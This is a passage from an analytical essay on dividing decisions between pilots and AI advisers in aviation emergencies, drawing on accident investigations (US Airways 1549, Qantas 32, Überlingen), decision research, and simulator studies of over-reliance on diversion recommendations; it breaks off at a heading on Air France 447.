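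The crew had a checklist for losing both engines, but Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft spend most of their time. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the checklist was three pages long, and the crew completed about a third of it, so they never reached the steps for landing on water. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that were too damaged to recover.

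The captain immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that generates electricity, although this step came much later in the checklist. That guaranteed electrical power and kept the flight computers in their normal mode, which protects against a stall. The NTSB concluded that the crew would not have reached this step if they had followed the checklist in order.

The captain also had to choose where to land. When the birds struck, the aircraft was about 4.5 miles from the nearest LaGuardia runway and 9.5 miles from Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey. He told investigators that turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice". If the aircraft had fallen short, it would have come down in a densely populated area.

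Investigators had pilots attempt the return in a simulator and obtained 15 usable runs.

| Runway attempted | Runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |

In all eight successful runs, the pilot turned towards the airport immediately. A real crew would first have had to understand what had happened and decide what to do. When a pilot waited 35 seconds to allow for this, the attempt to reach runway 13 failed.

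A single failed run is weak evidence, but arithmetic supports the result. The checklist gives a descent rate of 1,600 feet per minute without engines, and a glide of about 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height. In a 35-second delay, the aircraft therefore loses about 930 feet, or 2.3 miles of range, and it was also flying away from the airport during that time.

On these figures, even software that recognised the problem instantly and turned back would have had only about an even chance of reaching a runway. The river was probably the better choice, though still dangerous. The NTSB attributed the good outcome mostly to "fortuitous circumstances", including calm water, good visibility, nearby boats and life rafts that this flight was not required to carry.

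The captain also misjudged his speed during the descent. He thought he had kept to a safe speed, but in the last 200 feet the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that gives a proper margin above a stall. This contributed to the hard impact that damaged the fuselage. Investigators attributed the captain's error partly to stress and workload. The low-speed warning could not sound because terrain warnings took priority over it.

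The same pilot made an excellent decision and missed an important reading within a few minutes. This suggests software could have helped more by monitoring the airspeed than by choosing a landing site. The NTSB also wanted engines to show the crew whether thrust can be restored, because it thought pilots could not reasonably be expected to diagnose complex engine damage in an emergency.

### Qantas 32

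The crew of Qantas flight 32 had far more time and information, but much of the information was wrong. On 4 November 2010, an engine on their Airbus A380 burst about four minutes after take-off from Singapore with 469 people on board. The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, found that debris had cut about 650 wires and damaged the fuel, hydraulic, electrical and braking systems.

*QF32* (Shorrock, 2019) is an interview with the flight's captain, Richard de Crespigny. He said that the ECAM display began to fill with checklists, about 40 in the first second and another 60 over the next few minutes. A pilot in a simulator might work through four. De Crespigny said that he eventually lost his mental picture of the aircraft and could not absorb any more failures.

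Some of the checklists would have made things worse. The aircraft's computers often could not tell a cut wire from a real zero reading, so they reported nonexistent faults and missed real ones. On his website, QF32 (2015), de Crespigny calls this "garbage in, garbage out" and cites it as a reason aircraft still need pilots. An AI adviser relying on the same sensors would have started with the same false readings.

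The QF32 crew checked each warning by looking for signs of the same problem in related systems before carrying out a checklist. In a reply to a reader on QF32 (2012), de Crespigny says his first rule was never to act on a single indication. The pilots also decided against transferring more fuel between tanks because they did not know which parts of the fuel system were still intact.

The pilots had time for these checks because the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel. They flew a holding pattern near the airport and kept reviewing the decision to stay in the air. The first set of procedures took about 50 minutes.

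De Crespigny then stopped trying to work out everything that had failed and asked what still worked, an approach he took from NASA's handling of the Apollo 13 emergency. He told Donoghue (2011), in *A Black Swan Event*, that he would have been happy to build a small Cessna out of what remained. The crew needed only enough fuel, wings, flight controls, wheels and brakes to land.

This simplified the problem but did not show that the aircraft could land safely. To find out, the crew rehearsed the landing at a safe height, with the wheels and flaps down and the aircraft at approach speed. According to Donoghue, a gentle turn used 60 to 70% of the remaining movement of the ailerons, which control roll. The check was standard in the air force, but de Crespigny told Shorrock that neither Airbus nor the airline had it in their manuals at the time. He considered doing it his most important decision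 of the flight.

The crew also had trouble calculating the landing distance. They first entered the aircraft's maximum landing weight, and the software gave no result because the distance exceeded the runway. They then entered the actual weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, and the software calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres to spare. According to the ATSB, the heavier weight gave a shorter distance because the program applied an extra safety margin for each of the nine failed systems at or below the maximum weight, but applied the margin only once above it.

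The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway. Airbus later calculated that with maximum braking it could have stopped with 1,700 metres to spare, so the real safety margin was much larger than the crew's software had indicated.

It is hard to say how much the crew's improvisation contributed to the outcome. In later simulations, pilots kept control in every fuel imbalance tested, with only minor effects on handling. De Crespigny credits the teamwork of five experienced pilots, two of whom were aboard for training and checking. The ATSB agrees that the extra pilots were valuable, but thinks the usual crew would probably have responded in much the same way, though perhaps more slowly.

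The pilots also missed an emergency call from cabin staff who had seen the damaged wing. They mistook the horn for another system warning and cancelled it. They learned the extent of the fuel leak only after one of them went into the cabin to look.

### How experts recognise what to do

Psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, which grew out of research on firefighters, explains how experienced people make good decisions quickly. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 experienced commanders about 156 decisions. In about 80% of cases, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do. Commanders showed signs of comparing options side by side in fewer than 12% of the decisions.

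In Klein's model, an expert goes through up to three steps:

1. The expert recognises the situation as typical. This brings to mind a sensible goal, the cues to watch, what should happen next and a usual response.
2. If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out that response. If it seems likely to work, the expert does it. Otherwise, the expert adjusts it or considers another.
3. If events do not match expectations, the expert looks for more information and tries to construct an explanation that fits the facts.

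Under the model, people have to rely on the slower third step when no pattern matches. Experience still helps them judge whether an explanation is plausible, but it no longer gives them a tested response. The greatest danger may be a pattern that almost fits, because the expert then acts quickly and confidently on the wrong idea.

In the smoke emergency described earlier, a captain might first take the smell for a harmless one from the air conditioning and expect it to fade. The loss of an electrical bus doesn't fit that explanation. A good captain would look for an explanation that covers both, while a less careful captain might treat them as two unrelated minor problems.

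In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein argue that expert intuition can be trusted only when the environment contains regular patterns and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. They warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. Even an experienced pilot has had no practice with a truly new emergency, so the pilot's intuition does not deserve automatic trust there.

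Few emergencies are new in every respect. The US Airways captain had never lost both engines over New York, but he could judge that the aircraft was too low and slow to reach a runway. De Crespigny borrowed one method from spaceflight and another from the air force. Both pilots applied familiar ideas to a new problem, and some developers expect large language models to do the same.

Klein's evidence has limits too. People who describe a decision afterwards may make it sound neater than it was, and interviews about how experts decide do not measure how often those experts are right.

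### Familiar emergencies at unexpected moments

Experiments that measure how often pilots respond well give less favourable results. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams put 18 airline pilots through three emergencies they had all practised: an aerodynamic stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) links the study to recent crashes in which pilots had not applied the skills they learned in training.

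Each pilot faced the emergencies both as airlines usually present them in training and at less predictable moments. The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way to the usual presentations, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same events came unexpectedly.

All three emergencies had a known correct response, so the study did not test judgement in underspecified situations. It did show that practising a response is not enough if pilots have had little practice recognising when to use it. A crew that struggles to recognise an unexpected stall may find it even harder to recognise that no procedure fits.

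Part of the difficulty is startle, the body's immediate reaction to a sudden and intense event. Surprise is slightly different in that it comes from a mismatch between what a person expected and what happened. In a study of both effects, EASA warns that pilots may abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. Such reactions may have contributed to accidents such as the loss of Air France 447 in 2009.

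A strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds, according to a Flight Safety Foundation account of research by Michael Gillen. This is close to the 35 seconds that investigators allowed for the US Airways crew to understand the situation and choose a course. De Crespigny told Shorrock that pilots should act by habit during the first 30 seconds. He himself first held the aircraft's altitude and heading, and left the checklists until it was under control.

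An AI recommendation that requires careful thought would come at the worst time if it appeared during those first seconds. Unless the danger is immediate, the system should probably wait until the crew has stabilised the aircraft.

Pilots also respond poorly to some warnings that are correct. AVweb's *NBAA Pushes New Effort To Curb CFIT Accidents* reports that between 2017 and 2025, turbine-powered business aircraft had 38 accidents in which the crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle. These accidents killed 114 people. Most business aircraft already have terrain warnings, and the head of the trade association's project to reduce these accidents thinks the main limitation is how crews respond. But the figures leave out flights on which the crew heard a warning and pulled up in time.

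### The rescues that go uncounted

This omission affects most arguments about human error. In *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (Muntean, 2026), the chief executive of Merlin Labs, which is developing an automated pilot, says that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents and presents this as a reason to automate more of the pilot's work. The figure may be roughly right, but it does not show that automation would be safer.

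Investigators study flights that end in an accident or come close to one. If a pilot notices a bad fuel figure before departure or corrects a wrong altitude in the autopilot, the flight lands normally and no one investigates it. *Learning from Everyday Work* (2020), an issue of the European air traffic safety magazine HindSight, states that safety managers have traditionally learned from incidents and neglected day-to-day operations.

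The effect of replacing pilots with automation on the number of accidents would be

change = *R* + *N* − *H*

where *H* is the number of accidents caused by pilots that the automation would avoid, *R* is the number that pilots now prevent but the automation would not, and *N* is the number caused by new kinds of automation failure. The 80% figure gives an upper limit for *H*. It says nothing about *R* or *N*.

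In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), NASA researchers Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues tried to fill part of the gap. They started with about 244 million airline departures over ten years, of which 388 ended in accidents. If human error contributed to 80% of these accidents, it was involved in about 310. At the 20% malfunction rate from the earlier audits, crews dealt with a malfunction on nearly 49 million flights.

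For every accident involving human error, crews dealt with a malfunction and landed without an accident on about 157,000 flights. If automation eliminated all 310 accidents but turned 1 in 157,000 of those malfunctions into a new accident, the total number of accidents would be unchanged.

This calculation is a useful warning, but it measures how often pilots have an opportunity to help, not how often they are indispensable or how many lives they save. Most malfunctions are minor, and many of those flights would have ended safely if the pilots had done nothing. Conventional software could handle many others. The calculation also leaves out the occasions when pilots corrected their own mistakes, which a system without pilots would not need to do.

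The NASA team also studied how pilots and controllers adapt during ordinary work, using a scheme from safety research that divides resilient behaviour into anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. For example, a crew that carries extra fuel because storms are likely has anticipated a problem that may never appear in a record.

A better estimate would start with a random sample of normal flights. Reviewers would see the situation just before each crew intervention, but not what the crew did, and judge what would probably have happened if the crew had not intervened. Researchers could then run the same situations through the proposed automation. This would be slow and partly subjective, but it would estimate *R*, the number that matters.

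The shortage of records also distorts the case for pilots. US Airways 1549 and Qantas 32 are famous because they ended well, so as evidence they have the same weakness as the rescues in the transport workers' campaign film.

### Whether the skill survives automation

Even if pilots handle unfamiliar problems well today, they may not always do so. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate, which often includes the hardest cases.

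An operator who only monitors a process loses the practice needed to handle situations that procedures do not fit. Manual skills fade without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. The operator may also have to work out the recent history of the process after something goes wrong, whereas someone controlling it by hand would already know it.

Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated system usually learned the job by doing it themselves. Human backup may therefore seem to work well even though it depends on skills the next generation will not acquire. Her final irony was that the most reliable automation may require the most training, because operators so rarely need to intervene.

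In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler tested part of this argument by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised.

The pilots' reasoning skills had held up less well. Without the usual automation, pilots often had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. The results suggest that these skills may depend on how actively pilots stay involved while the automation is flying. Because the study compared pilots at a single point in time, it cannot prove that automation caused the weakness.

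This matters for AI advisers because they would take over reasoning tasks as well as control of the aircraft. Hand-flying practice would not replace the experience of choosing an airport, and a pilot's hand-flying could look fine in a check while their judgement was getting worse.

The most direct evidence on AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations performed without the software, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the software was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

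The speed of the decline is worrying, because the study covered only three months before and three months after the change. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the software caused the decline, people can quickly lose part of an established skill, even when they still do some of the work unaided.

But the software may not have caused the whole decline. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original rate. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced, so fatigue, time pressure or a different mix of patients may have contributed. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for several months, and then tested all of them without it, would measure the software's effect more reliably.

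Spotting a growth on a screen is also quite different from diagnosing a combination of faults. The closest parallel in a cockpit may be noticing an odd reading before any warning appears. In EASA's survey on the ethics of AI, aviation professionals too worried that knowledge and abilities could degrade if AI took over tasks even partly, although the survey measured opinion rather than skill.

In Klein's model, pilots build up a store of patterns by making ordinary decisions and seeing how they turn out. An adviser could also weaken their judgement by reducing this practice. After making 50 diversion decisions, a captain has learned something about weather, fuel and runways that may help with the 51st, even if it is unlike the others. If the captain has instead been approving the software's recommendations, the main lesson may be that the software is usually right.

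If captains named an airport before seeing the software's list, as suggested earlier to keep the list from steering their choice, they would also keep some of this practice. They would get feedback on their own reasoning during routine flights. This step would take a little time, and the crew could skip it in an urgent case.

### Training for the unexpected

Simulator training can also provide practice, but only if pilots do not know what will happen. At US Airways, training for the loss of both engines began at 25,000 feet and always ended with an engine restarting, so pilots never had to choose a place to land without power. The NTSB found that this training followed Airbus's recommendations and normal industry practice.

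The board's findings, reproduced in the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025), recommend an exercise in which pilots lose both engines at low altitude and must think critically, decide which tasks to drop and manage their workload. A new checklist would help with the next low-altitude engine failure, but practice in setting priorities might also help with problems that no checklist covers.

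In one simulator experiment, researchers tested whether unpredictable training produces this wider benefit. Two groups of ten pilots learned to manage aircraft control problems. One group had predictable practice, while the other had varied problems without knowing what would come next. Both groups then faced a surprise problem that required them to apply what they had learned.

The group with varied training did significantly better on the surprise problem. The two groups did equally well on tests they expected, so the unpredictable training did not seem to harm ordinary performance. It left the pilots no less surprised, but apparently helped them use their knowledge better despite the surprise.

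The experiment had only 20 pilots, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The surprise problem was also related to the training, so the experiment does not show that pilots would do better with a completely different kind of emergency. It also does not show how long the effect lasts, which matters because airline pilots may wait months between simulator sessions.

Airlines would also have to keep inventing new scenarios, since pilots talk to one another and would soon know what to expect. Some required checks need standard exercises so that examiners can compare pilots fairly. A sensible compromise would keep those exercises for testing basic competence and set aside ungraded time for unfamiliar problems, including some in which the AI adviser is wrong or unavailable.

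## Ways of dividing decisions between pilot and system

Training can prepare pilots for an adviser that is wrong or unavailable, but the adviser's design determines how much thinking they do on flights when it works. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) lists ten levels of automation described by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines. They run from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human. In between, the computer may offer many options, a few or just one. It may act when the person approves, act unless the person objects in time, or act first and report afterwards.

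The table below applies six designs to the smoke emergency, in which the crew must choose between a near, wet runway and a far, dry one. It assumes that the software rates the far airport higher because it treats the anti-skid fault as real.

| Design | What the system does | What the captain still has to think through |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Shows flight times, runways and stopping distances | What is wrong, which risks matter most and where to go |
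| Ranked options | Lists the far airport first and the near one second | Whether the order is right and what the ranking left out |
| One recommendation | Proposes the far airport | Whether to accept it, and what the alternatives are |
| Action after consent | Flies to the far airport once the captain presses a button | Whether to press it |
| Action unless vetoed | Turns towards the far airport after 30 seconds | Whether to object, within 30 seconds |
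| Action with later report | Turns, then tells the crew | Whether to reverse a turn already under way |

Under all six designs, the captain has to find a likely cause for the smell, judge whether the brakes work, and weigh a fire against an overrun to catch a mistake. Only the first design requires the captain to do this before anything happens. Under the veto design, a captain who spends the 30 seconds putting on an oxygen mask accepts the far airport by default.

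A veto can still be reasonable for small, frequent decisions. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes a control-tower assistant that proposes a new order for arrivals and departures and applies it if the controller does nothing for a short time. The controller can usually reorder the aircraft again a minute later. A diversion is harder to undo, especially if the new airport lies in the opposite direction from the original one.

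### Grading four functions separately

Sheridan's ten levels mostly describe who decides and who acts, so they are little use for classifying a system that only gathers or interprets data. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore graded four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can range from manual to fully automatic. They recommend that designers first assess how a proposed level would affect the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and then consider the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

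In the smoke emergency, a designer could reasonably choose a different level for each function:

- **Gathering:** High. The system collects the weather, runway data and fault messages, and the crew adds the smell.
- **Analysing:** High for arithmetic, such as stopping distances with and without anti-skid. Lower for the cause of the faults, where the system might suggest an explanation for the crew to check.
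- **Deciding:** Low. The captain weighs the risks and chooses the airport.
- **Acting:** High once the captain has chosen. The system enters the route and flies it, which gives the crew time to look for the source of the smoke.

On a single scale, a captain who wanted this much help with flying would also have to give up some say over the destination.

The boundaries between the functions are less clear in practice. For example, a display that colours the near runway red does part of the deciding as well as the analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four grades are useful for describing a design, but predicting how pilots will use it therefore requires an experiment.

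### Recommendations compared with continuous support

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, ran such an experiment with 32 professional pilots from German airlines. Each pilot sat alone at an Airbus A320 simulator, with a tablet that showed a table of nearby airports. The pilots had to choose where to divert after an engine failure near Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the sea north of Tenerife, and the sudden closure of Hamburg airport.

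The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight. One group had only the table and no AI. The second had "recommendations", where the software ranked the airports and marked at most three of them once an emergency began. The third had "continuous support", where the software highlighted possible problems at each airport throughout the flight but never ranked the airports. The last group had continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

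In the Hamburg scenario, the software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for other aircraft bound for Hamburg that would fill it up. Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that the software used only the information in the table. The researchers counted it as over-reliance if a pilot chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after the engine failure, compared with no AI |
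|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

The difference between six pilots and one is statistically significant, which is fairly good evidence that recommendations can stop pilots from considering what the software leaves out. The two pilots in the recommendations group who thought of the traffic had both ignored the software's suggestions and worked out their own options.

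The evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations is much weaker. The researchers did not test the AI versions against each other on this measure, and chance alone would produce a gap of six against four or wider, in the same direction, about 30% of the time. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) nevertheless write in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* that continuous support led to less over-reliance.

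The results on speed are more surprising, because recommendations are supposed to save time. After the heart attack, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.073). Many pilots with both had already picked Casablanca in case of an urgent landing, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan, while pilots with only the recommendation had to check it from scratch. After the closure of Hamburg, when nobody was in a hurry, all four groups took about the same time.

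Continuous support can also bias pilots' decisions through its colours, even though it only displays information and gives no ranking. The software highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which was a good choice. One pilot said the red had drawn attention towards Hanover, even though the runway condition was acceptable.

The experiment had other limits. On an airliner, a second pilot might have mentioned the traffic. The "AI" was a scoring formula the researchers tuned by hand. The missing factor was one experienced pilots know about, so the study tested whether they would look beyond the software, not whether they could handle an unforeseen problem.

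### How pilots would adapt such tools

In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed eight pilots, who averaged more than 10,000 flying hours, about two mock-ups of a diversion aid. One mock-up ranked the airports and the other only highlighted possible problems. The researchers asked what the pilots would do if the software did not know about a no-fly zone around the airport that looked best.

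The pilots disliked the question. They said they would not trust the software blindly, but they also did not want to check its answer during an emergency. One said that checking would take more attention than making the decision alone. This is a serious problem for any design that relies on the pilot to catch errors, because the pilots saw having to check as a reason not to use the software.

The interviews suggest making the software easier to adapt. Five of the eight pilots wanted to be able to hide airports. Others wanted to add distant ones, see how old the data were, or follow a link from a warning to the original report. Zhang and colleagues call this "appropriation", meaning that people use a tool in ways its designers did not plan.

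Pilots in the later experiment did this when they could. Some edited the ranking criteria to see whether their preferred option would rank first. One pilot reconsidered after failing to get that result. Another suggested adding an empty column for factors the designers had left out. In the smoke emergency, the crew could use such a column to record that the anti-skid might be working after all.

Not all the pilots wanted the least intrusive design. Five of the eight preferred the mock-up that ranked airports, partly because it was less cluttered, and two preferred the one with highlights. Five said they would like a combination of the two.

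### Why early understanding may help more than a late answer

An answer that the software gives after an emergency has begun saves time only if the crew accepts it without much checking. To check it properly, they need to know about the airports, the weather and the state of the aircraft, which they then have to learn when they are busiest. If the software has helped them follow these things since take-off, they can check the answer against what they already know.

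Understanding the situation early also helps the pilot when the software's answer is wrong. Suppose the captain in the smoke emergency has known for an hour that the near runway is wet and 1,900 metres long. If the anti-skid message disappears or the smoke thickens, the captain can reconsider at once. A captain who has seen only "far airport recommended" has little information to use in reconsidering that recommendation.

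Such support can matter when a problem develops slowly, as in a 2000 accident that Zhang and colleagues describe. The landing gear of a Hapag-Lloyd flight from Crete to Hanover did not fully retract, which increased fuel consumption. The captain chose not to land at nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because it suited the airline better, and the aircraft ran out of fuel just short of the runway. A display that kept updating which airports were within reach might have shown the fuel margin shrinking, if its calculations had allowed for the extra drag.

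However, preparation helps less if the emergency is not the one the pilot prepared for. In the Hamburg scenario, pilots with continuous support had mostly planned for an urgent landing, and those plans helped little when they had an hour to find a convenient airport. After the engine failure, they spent several minutes securing the engine and then had to reorient themselves because the aircraft had moved. An unforeseen emergency could easily disrupt a pilot's plans in both ways. Knowing the runways and weather should still help, but a destination chosen in advance may not.

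Recommendations also help when time is short. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes a diversion aid that proposes up to three airports in less than a minute, whereas a crew may need 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable one. With a possible fire on board and the nearest runway 18 minutes away, the time saved could matter more than the risk of bias.

### Over-reliance as a design problem

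Zhang and Reicherts report that people relied too much on a system's recommendations more often as they gained experience with it, even when they used it only in short sessions spread over a longer period. People also relied on recommendations appropriately in easy decisions but much less so in hard ones. Pilots who cannot work out the answer themselves have nothing to compare a recommendation with, so their over-reliance is not necessarily careless, and telling them to be more critical does not give them a way to check it.

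One way to divide a decision is to have the person reason first and the system respond. In a study of investment decisions, one version of a language model recommended funds, while another asked people to describe their own plan and then commented on it. People who wrote their own plan had slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades. But they found the direct recommendations better for fresh ideas, and preferences between the two versions were evenly split.

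A cockpit assistant could work in a similar way. The captain might say, "I want the near runway because I think something is burning." The assistant could then point out, if the wiring description confirms it, that the dead electrical bus supplies this aircraft's anti-skid system. This comment is easier to check than a ranking of airports because it addresses a specific step in the captain's reasoning.

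Comments can also come too late, because people find it hard to change a plan once they have settled on it. The best time may be when the captain has a rough idea but has not yet announced a decision. One pilot in the diversion experiment compared this to good practice between two pilots, where the captain holds back an opinion so the first officer can offer an independent one.

### Fixed and changing allocation

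Graded autonomy gives the system more or less authority according to the task, the conditions or the risk, whereas the designs described so far keep the same division of work throughout the flight. EASA distinguishes between the full set of tasks a system may perform and those it is performing at a given moment. For systems that act under human oversight (Level 2), the full set is fixed in advance.

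EASA's two kinds of teamwork differ in how they divide tasks between pilot and system. In *cooperation* (Level 2A), the system helps the pilot achieve the pilot's goal, and the developer decides beforehand who does what and when. In *collaboration* (Level 2B), the pilot and the system work toward a shared goal and can redistribute tasks during the flight. Collaboration requires much more communication because each must track what the other is doing.

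EASA gives the example of a descent in which the system controls speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot controls attitude and trim. The pilot does not use the throttles, because a task can never be assigned to both at once.

A designer also has to decide who may start a change:

- **The pilot.** This keeps authority clear, but adds a task when the pilot is already busy.
- **A rule written in advance.** For example, the software might stop ranking airports whenever two unrelated faults appear. Pilots can learn such a rule, but it has the same gap as a declared operational design domain.
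- **The system, based on the pilot's state.** This is one form of adaptive automation, which Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-automation interaction research*, trace from its origins to methods for classifying an operator's condition.

One prototype of the last kind uses breathing, heart rate and skin sensors to detect when a pilot flying alone is startled. It compares where the pilot is looking with where the pilot should look under standard procedures, and highlights the right instrument. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, it helped airline pilots regain control quickly after a simulated lightning strike. It only directs attention, and the pilot can switch it off. Because it relies on standard procedures, it would be less useful when no procedure fits. Pilots may also worry that recordings of their heart rate could affect whether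 they are judged medically fit to fly.

Giving such a system authority over decisions would be much riskier. Pilots are likely to be most stressed in strange emergencies, so software that gained authority as stress rose would have the most authority where its training helps least. A safer rule would let the system offer to take over flying and radio work, but let only the pilot hand over the choice of airport, unless the pilot was incapacitated. After a second fault, the software could also stop ranking airports but keep flying the route, so as not to add to the crew's work.

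### The digital air traffic controller

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has applied changing allocation to air traffic control. *LOKI* (Bruder, 2024) describes a project, running from April 2022 to March 2026, that developed a "digital controller" through workshops with users. The software can perform some control tasks and coordinate the division of tasks with a human controller.

The motive is partly economic. *Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"* estimates that delays caused by air traffic control constraints, particularly staff shortages, cost European airlines around €1.9 billion a year. Two controllers normally share a sector, or block of airspace. The stated aim in DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* is to let one controller manage a sector with the software.

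DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that, in simulations, a human and the digital controller together handled up to 25% more traffic than the sector's current maximum. This is promising for normal operation, although "up to" means that 25% was the best result, not the average. The announcement does not cover what happens if the software fails while the sector is that full.

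An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose a sector can accept 40 aircraft an hour and each takes 15 minutes to cross it. On average, two controllers share

40 × 15/60 = 10 aircraft.

With 25% more traffic, the average rises to 12.5. If the software fails, one person has to manage all of them. Even if neighbouring sectors stop sending aircraft immediately, the number left after *t* minutes is about

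12.5 × (1 − *t*/15)

If a controller can safely manage six aircraft alone, the overload lasts nearly eight minutes. In reality it would last longer, because aircraft close to the boundary would still arrive and holding others back would add to neighbouring controllers' workload.

The controller would still have the right to override the software, but that right is of little use if nobody can do the software's work. The safe amount of traffic therefore depends on the backup as well as on how well the team performs when everything works. DLR's partners could keep a second controller on standby, which would reduce the savings, or build independent backup software. They could also limit traffic to what one person can manage during a failure, but that might eliminate the whole 25% increase in capacity. Simulating a failure at 125% of capacity would test whether the remaining controller has the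 workable role that EASA asks for.

### Überlingen and the limits of human authority

On the night of 1 July 2002, one controller in Zurich was covering two workstations. Maintenance had degraded his radar system and disabled the main telephone lines. Two aircraft in his airspace, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757, were on course to collide. According to the German investigators' 2004 report, he noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

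Seven seconds after the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, the onboard collision-avoidance equipment issued instructions for them to climb and for the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the equipment, so both aircraft descended. They collided over the German town of Überlingen about 36 seconds after the equipment's first instructions, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

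Either source of orders might have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The equipment had an advantage, because the units on the two aircraft communicate to give the crews opposite orders. The controller could not see these orders and did not know he was contradicting one of them. The investigators also found that the rules on using the equipment were incomplete and partly contradictory.

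In 2003 ICAO, the UN aviation body, made it explicit that pilots must follow a collision-avoidance order even if it contradicts the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the order. Once a crew reports that it is responding to such an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict with the other aircraft is over.

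Human authority is therefore already limited in ordinary airline flying, and the division of work is almost the reverse of the one suggested for the smoke emergency. The equipment gathers and analyses the data and decides what to do, and on many aircraft the pilot only carries out the order.

This works because the problem is unusually well defined. The danger is measurable, and the equipment selects from only a few manoeuvres. Crews have only seconds to act, and two crews deciding independently could easily choose the same direction. The equipment follows rules that engineers wrote and tested in advance, so its success is not evidence that pilots should obey a learned model.

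The smoke emergency has few of these features, and the crew has minutes instead of seconds. If another aircraft crossed the plane's path on the way to the runway, the captain would have to obey the collision-avoidance order at once and then still decide where to land.

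## How control is handed back to the pilot

A collision-avoidance order requires one simple manoeuvre from the crew and is usually over within a minute. Handing a whole task back to the crew is harder because the automation usually disconnects when something has gone wrong, so the pilot has to take control of the aircraft and deal with the problem at the same time.

### The stages and the time they need

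A handover from automation to a person has seven stages:

1. The system detects that it has reached a limit.
2. It alerts the person.
3. It passes on control, ideally with the context: what has failed, what still works and what it was doing.
4. The person notices the alert.
5. The person understands the situation.
6. The person decides what to do.
7. The person acts.

The handover can succeed only if

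*T* > *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*₇

where *T* is the time from the start of the problem to the last moment at which the right action still works, and each *t* is the length of one stage. Suppose a fault leaves 40 seconds. The system takes 5 seconds to detect it and 2 to raise the alert and transfer control. The pilot then needs 2 seconds to notice, 20 to understand, 5 to decide and 3 to act. That makes 37 seconds, so the pilot succeeds with 3 to spare.

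A design that works for the average pilot can still fail often. If the total is normally distributed across crews with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, about 38% of crews would need more than the 40 seconds. The designer would have to provide about 68 seconds to reduce failures to 1 in 1,000. Real response times tend to have a long slow tail, so even 68 seconds might be too little.

Understanding the situation is usually the longest and least predictable stage, and its length depends heavily on how much context the system gives the pilot. Disconnecting with only an alarm saves a second, but the pilot may then need 20 more seconds to work out what is happening.

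The formula also simplifies how pilots behave. A pilot may act before understanding the situation, and the wrong action can shorten *T*. Both happened on Air France flight 447.

### Air France 447

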